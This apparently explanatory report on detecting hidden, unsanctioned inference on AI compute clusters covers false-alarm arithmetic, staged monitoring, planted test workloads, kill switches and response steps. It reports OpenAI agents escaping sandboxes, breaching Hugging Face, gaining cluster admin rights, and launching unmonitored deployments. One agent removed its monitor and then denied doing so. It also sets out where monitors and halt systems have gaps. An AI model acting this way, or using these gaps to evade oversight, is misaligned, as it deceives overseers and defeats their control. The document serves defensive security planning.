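Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and one job in 100,000 contains unsanctioned inference. A detector flags 99% of the jobs that contain hidden work and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- False alarms: 10,000 × 1% = about 100 a day.
- True alarms: 10,000 × 1/100,000 × 99% = 0.099 a day, or about one every ten days.

Staff would check about 1,000 innocent jobs for each one with hidden work. At half an hour per alarm, checking 100 alarms a day would take 50 hours. Staff would also have good reason to expect each new alarm to be false, which would make them more likely to dismiss the real one.

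Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only about one true alarm every three years, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 90 false alarms every day.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per job is hard to achieve. The 12.5-hour tax-law job contains 1,500 periods of 30 seconds, so the 3% error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would produce about 45 false flags on each GPU. A monitor could respond only to a longer pattern of flags, but it would then miss some short bursts of hidden work.

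False alarms already limit how OpenAI responds to its monitors, which mainly examine what its agents write and do. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system, only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Staff handle alerts about most other traffic only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

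### When a second signal helps

Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only the jobs that both flag. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag 0.01% of innocent jobs (1% × 1%), or one false alarm a day. They will still both flag 98% of the jobs with hidden work. Staff would then check about ten innocent jobs for each real case.

Two detectors are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other on the same job more likely. Detectors on the same cluster are often not independent, because one change can affect both. Suppose a research team adopts a new reinforcement-learning method with longer rollouts and uses it in 50 jobs a day. Compute accounting shows more GPU time than the old baseline, and the GPU counters show more text generation than usual, so both detectors flag all 50 jobs. If those jobs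 make up half of each detector's false alarms, requiring two flags leaves about 50 false alarms a day instead of the one expected if the detectors were independent.

The detectors can also miss the same hidden work. A few minutes of extra sampling may fall within the normal variation of both running time and average GPU activity, so the true joint detection rate could be far below 98%.

Pairs of signals are therefore more useful when the two normally have different innocent causes. A new training method changes how long a job generates text, but it doesn't normally make an undeclared program open a checkpoint. An unexplained rise in generation and an undeclared program opening a checkpoint are together much stronger evidence than two separate measurements of the rise. Some signals justify an investigation without a second alarm, such as a job trying to open the company's most capable weights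 without approval.

When many jobs raise alarms for the same reason, such as a new method, an investigator can examine a few of them and record a new baseline. The investigator should still compare the remaining jobs with that baseline before clearing them, because one might also contain hidden work.

### A staged procedure

The company can run light checks on every job and save intensive ones for the jobs that need them. The first check would use records that the cluster already produces, such as GPU hours, hardware counters, process lists and token counts from a central sampler. Software would compare these records with the job's purpose statement and baseline.

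Flagged jobs would go to detailed profiling, and any that profiling could not clear would need to be re-run on trusted machines or investigated by a person. The table continues the example and assumes that profiling clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true alarms.

| Stage | Jobs examined each day | False alarms left | Share of hidden work still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive check | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
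| Detailed profiling | 100 | 10 | 94% |
| Re-execution or human investigation | 10 | Few, if the investigation is thorough | At most 94% |

Ten investigations a day is manageable, even if each takes two hours. A colleague's report of strange GPU use could send a job straight to the second stage. Anthropic relied on this kind of report in its April assessment.

Short jobs may finish before anyone can profile them, so the company should keep their first-stage records, exact code and settings for long enough to investigate afterwards. It should also profile a random sample of unflagged jobs, in case the first check misses a whole category of hidden work.

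OpenAI stages its monitoring similarly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to test the evidence. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive workloads, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

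OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that passes the first classifiers to the next stage. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go directly to the reviewing model. A company looking for hidden inference could likewise send jobs that load its most capable weights directly to the reviewing model.

### Measuring detection with planted workloads

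Real cases are too rare to show how well the system works. In the example, only about 36 jobs a year contain hidden work. If staff found 18, they could not tell whether that was all of them or half. Random profiling of unflagged jobs would take a long time to reveal the difference. If the first check missed half of the cases and the company profiled 5% of the unflagged jobs, catching every case in that sample, it would find one missed case about every 400 days.

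The security team can instead plant test cases. With permission, it runs a harmless model for an undeclared purpose inside an approved job and records whether each stage flags it. The number of tests limits how precisely the team can estimate the detection rate. If the system detects all 300 planted cases, the team can be about 95% confident that the system's detection rate for similar cases is at least 99%. If it detects 95 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The tests need little compute, since 300 ten-minute runs on one GPU take 50 GPU-hours.

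The planted cases should cover separate processes, extra requests to an existing sampler, and undeclared training. The team should report a detection rate for each, because an average of 80% could mean that the system detects every separate process but almost no extra requests. The team should also vary the amount of hidden work to find the smallest amount the system reliably detects.

Investigators shouldn't know which alarms are tests, or the exercise will measure only the software's performance. Someone outside the investigation must keep a protected list of the planted jobs, so that a person who hid real work can't claim it was an authorised test. Regular tests would also give investigators true alarms more often than once every ten days, which should make them less inclined to dismiss the next alarm.

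OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. When it replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. The company did not publish numerical detection rates, according to Diario TI.

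Outside testers can find gaps that a company's own tests miss. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the version of OpenAI's system in use until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Planted workloads could reveal such a gap only if some of them used the affected route.

A planted workload also shows only whether the system can detect the work that the security team thought to plant. An AI reviewer might flag a planted job because it looks staged, which would make the measured detection rate too high. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that as models improve, they become better at noticing inconsistent data and obstacles that seem designed to test them.

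### Responding to a credible alarm

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* also reports confusion about whether to stop the run.

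A similar delay would make a small case of hidden inference much larger. In two and a half hours, eight GPUs generating 500 tokens a second each would produce 36 million tokens. The company should decide in advance who can stop a job and on what evidence, then follow a fixed sequence:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the process list, open files, network connections, sampler logs and latest checkpoint to storage that the job cannot change.
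2. **Suspend the job.** Stop its processes and GPU work but keep its memory, which may hold the only copy of the private questions and answers.
3. **Revoke its credentials.** Block the job and anything it started from loading weights, sampling from the central service or submitting more jobs.
4. **Check related jobs.** Look for jobs with the same account, agent, script or container image, and for jobs that read files the suspect job wrote.

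Staff should not delay the suspension to collect evidence. If data is leaving the cluster, they should block the connection immediately and copy the records afterwards. Continuous logging makes this easier, because the most important records are already on another machine. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation.

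Revoking credentials leaves the weights in GPU memory, so staff have to end the suspended processes before they return the node to other users. They should also quarantine the job's checkpoints, which may contain the results of undeclared training.

The company can test this sequence with a planted workload. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends such a drill for network operators that use AI agents. An employee withdraws an agent's permission halfway through a task. Someone then checks independently that its queued actions have stopped, its credentials no longer work, its delegated tasks have ended and the logs have recorded what happened. On a cluster, the drill should include a second job started by the first.

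Not every alarm justifies suspending a job. A half-hour stop loses four GPU-hours on an eight-GPU job, but 2,944 on a job using 5,888 GPUs. Slowing a job or removing its access to shared files, as AEGIS does for lesser violations, can limit the danger while staff investigate. Even a large job should be stopped after an unapproved attempt to load the most capable weights, because stopping it over a false alarm would do much less harm than a persistent rogue deployment could.

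### What OpenAI's monitoring and halt system cover

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, which began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. At that rate, a job with 100 GPU-hours of sampling would need another 20 for monitoring, although OpenAI says the amount varies substantially between workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools.

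In November, OpenAI also introduced a central halt system for its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research inference workload and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must include its identification number in every request for tokens. Before answering, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. Once staff or a monitor ends the authorisation, every engine refuses the job's requests.

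OpenAI put this check in the inference engines because researchers write and change the jobs' own code too often to rely on that code for critical protection. The engines temporarily store earlier authorisations to handle the volume of requests, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. That delay doesn't include the time a monitor or a person needs to notice the problem and decide to act. If Control Room fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests. Diario TI reports that this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models at launch, and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest.

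Together, these controls cover model transcripts and inference requests much better than other computation inside a job. Control Room can cut off the tax-law job's access to its model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's underlying process may keep running. If that process has loaded a private copy of the model, it can keep sampling without going through a controlled engine.

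| Hidden work | Transcript monitoring | Control Room | GPU and node records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions to the job's approved sampler | Can read the questions and answers | Can refuse further requests | Look much like approved sampling |
| A private copy of the model | Can read the agent's actions as it sets up the copy | Cannot stop a copy that runs outside its engines | Can show the extra process, weight files and memory use |
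| Undeclared training | Can read the agent's actions as it writes or starts the code | Does not directly stop weight updates | Can show extra training steps and data reads |

OpenAI continuously searches for inference engines that run without Control Room or have disabled it. This is the closest the published system comes to detecting a private model. How useful it is depends on what the search covers. A search of every process on every node could find a model server that a job started for itself, but a search of only the registered deployments would miss it.

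Monitoring an agent also doesn't guarantee that what it launches is monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI's monitors still covered the agent but not the deployment. In one disclosed case, an agent removed the monitor during an engineering task and then denied it when its user asked. Like the incident on Anthropic's cluster, these cases involved assigned work without the usual safeguards, so they resemble rogue deployments but not unsanctioned inference. OpenAI plans to automatically end workloads that don't meet its monitoring requirements.

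A company that already has transcript monitoring and a central way to halt jobs would therefore gain most from adding node records and compute accounting. These work best for detecting private copies of a model, which transcripts cover least. Transcripts are better evidence of extra questions sent to an approved sampler.

### Employees, intruders and misaligned models

Hidden sampling looks the same on a GPU whoever started it, which is a good argument for building one set of controls against employees, outside intruders and misaligned models. But these three groups differ in what they can access, what they know about the monitoring and how they might influence it.

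| | Access | Knowledge of the monitoring | Ability to influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Legitimate accounts, sometimes with administrator rights | May know the rules and the people who investigate alarms | May edit rules, approve exceptions or persuade colleagues |
| Intruder | Whatever a stolen account or compromised machine permits | Usually has to discover it, unless internal documents are within reach | Limited at first, but extensive after gaining administrator rights |
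| Misaligned model | The permissions of its agents, which may run many jobs at once | Often not told about it, but may read its code or documentation | May write monitoring code, review alarms or persuade other agents |

These categories can overlap. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to Diario TI. They had started in an approved evaluation but now had the powers of a successful intruder, so the company could no longer fully rely on records stored only on the affected nodes.

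A halt system outside the job's control, protected node records and restrictions on weights all help against agents, employees and intruders, provided that no single account can change them. Transcript monitoring helps mainly against agents. It can reveal an agent's plan before it acts, but an employee or intruder may write a script without leaving any reasoning to read.

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. As with code review, a reviewing model from the same family as the suspect model might share its blind spots or help conceal the unsanctioned inference. A company could use a different model for part of the review and have people check a random sample of dismissed alarms.

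The response also has to depend on who or what is responsible. If it is one employee, suspending that person's account may be enough while the company investigates. After an intrusion, staff must look for other stolen credentials and hidden ways back in. If a model caused the problem, other agents with the same weights may behave similarly, so revoking one agent's credential does not remove the cause.

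If a company penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when monitors flag the sample. Using hidden-inference alarms as a training signal would likewise risk teaching agents to evade the alarms.

### Employee privacy and research delays

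Job records also reveal what employees do. A process list may show when someone works and which experiments fail, and prompts can contain private messages or personal data. The staged procedure reduces this intrusion if the first check uses only measurements and file names, and staff need a second person's permission to read prompts. The company should record each time someone opens a prompt, delete the stored prompts after a fixed period unless they are needed for an investigation, and keep job records out of performance reviews.

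False alarms create privacy problems as well as extra work. If 1,000 researchers ran the 10,000 daily jobs, the single detector would wrongly flag each person's work about once every ten days. It would be unfair to treat such a common alarm as an accusation, so the first response should be a routine technical question to the job's owner. Someone independent should check the answer, because the owner may have hidden the work or may not know what an agent added.

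Automatically suspending jobs after every first-stage alarm would slow research. Stopping 100 legitimate jobs a day for half an hour each would lose 50 hours of job time. Waiting for detailed profiling would reduce the daily loss to five hours, but hidden work could continue in the meantime. As with approvals, the company could apply the strictest rule, immediate suspension, only to jobs that use its most capable weights or have broad network permissions.

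Security work can delay research much more than individual false alarms do. OpenAI said its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of workloads were still paused until they met those standards. The standards mainly addressed containment, so their effects do not show how much a detector for hidden inference would disrupt research. The disruption from a halt system that refuses all requests during an outage is clearer, since one fault can interrupt every job that needs a model. OpenAI accepts that disruption for frontier research because a job could otherwise escape the halt whenever the system failed.
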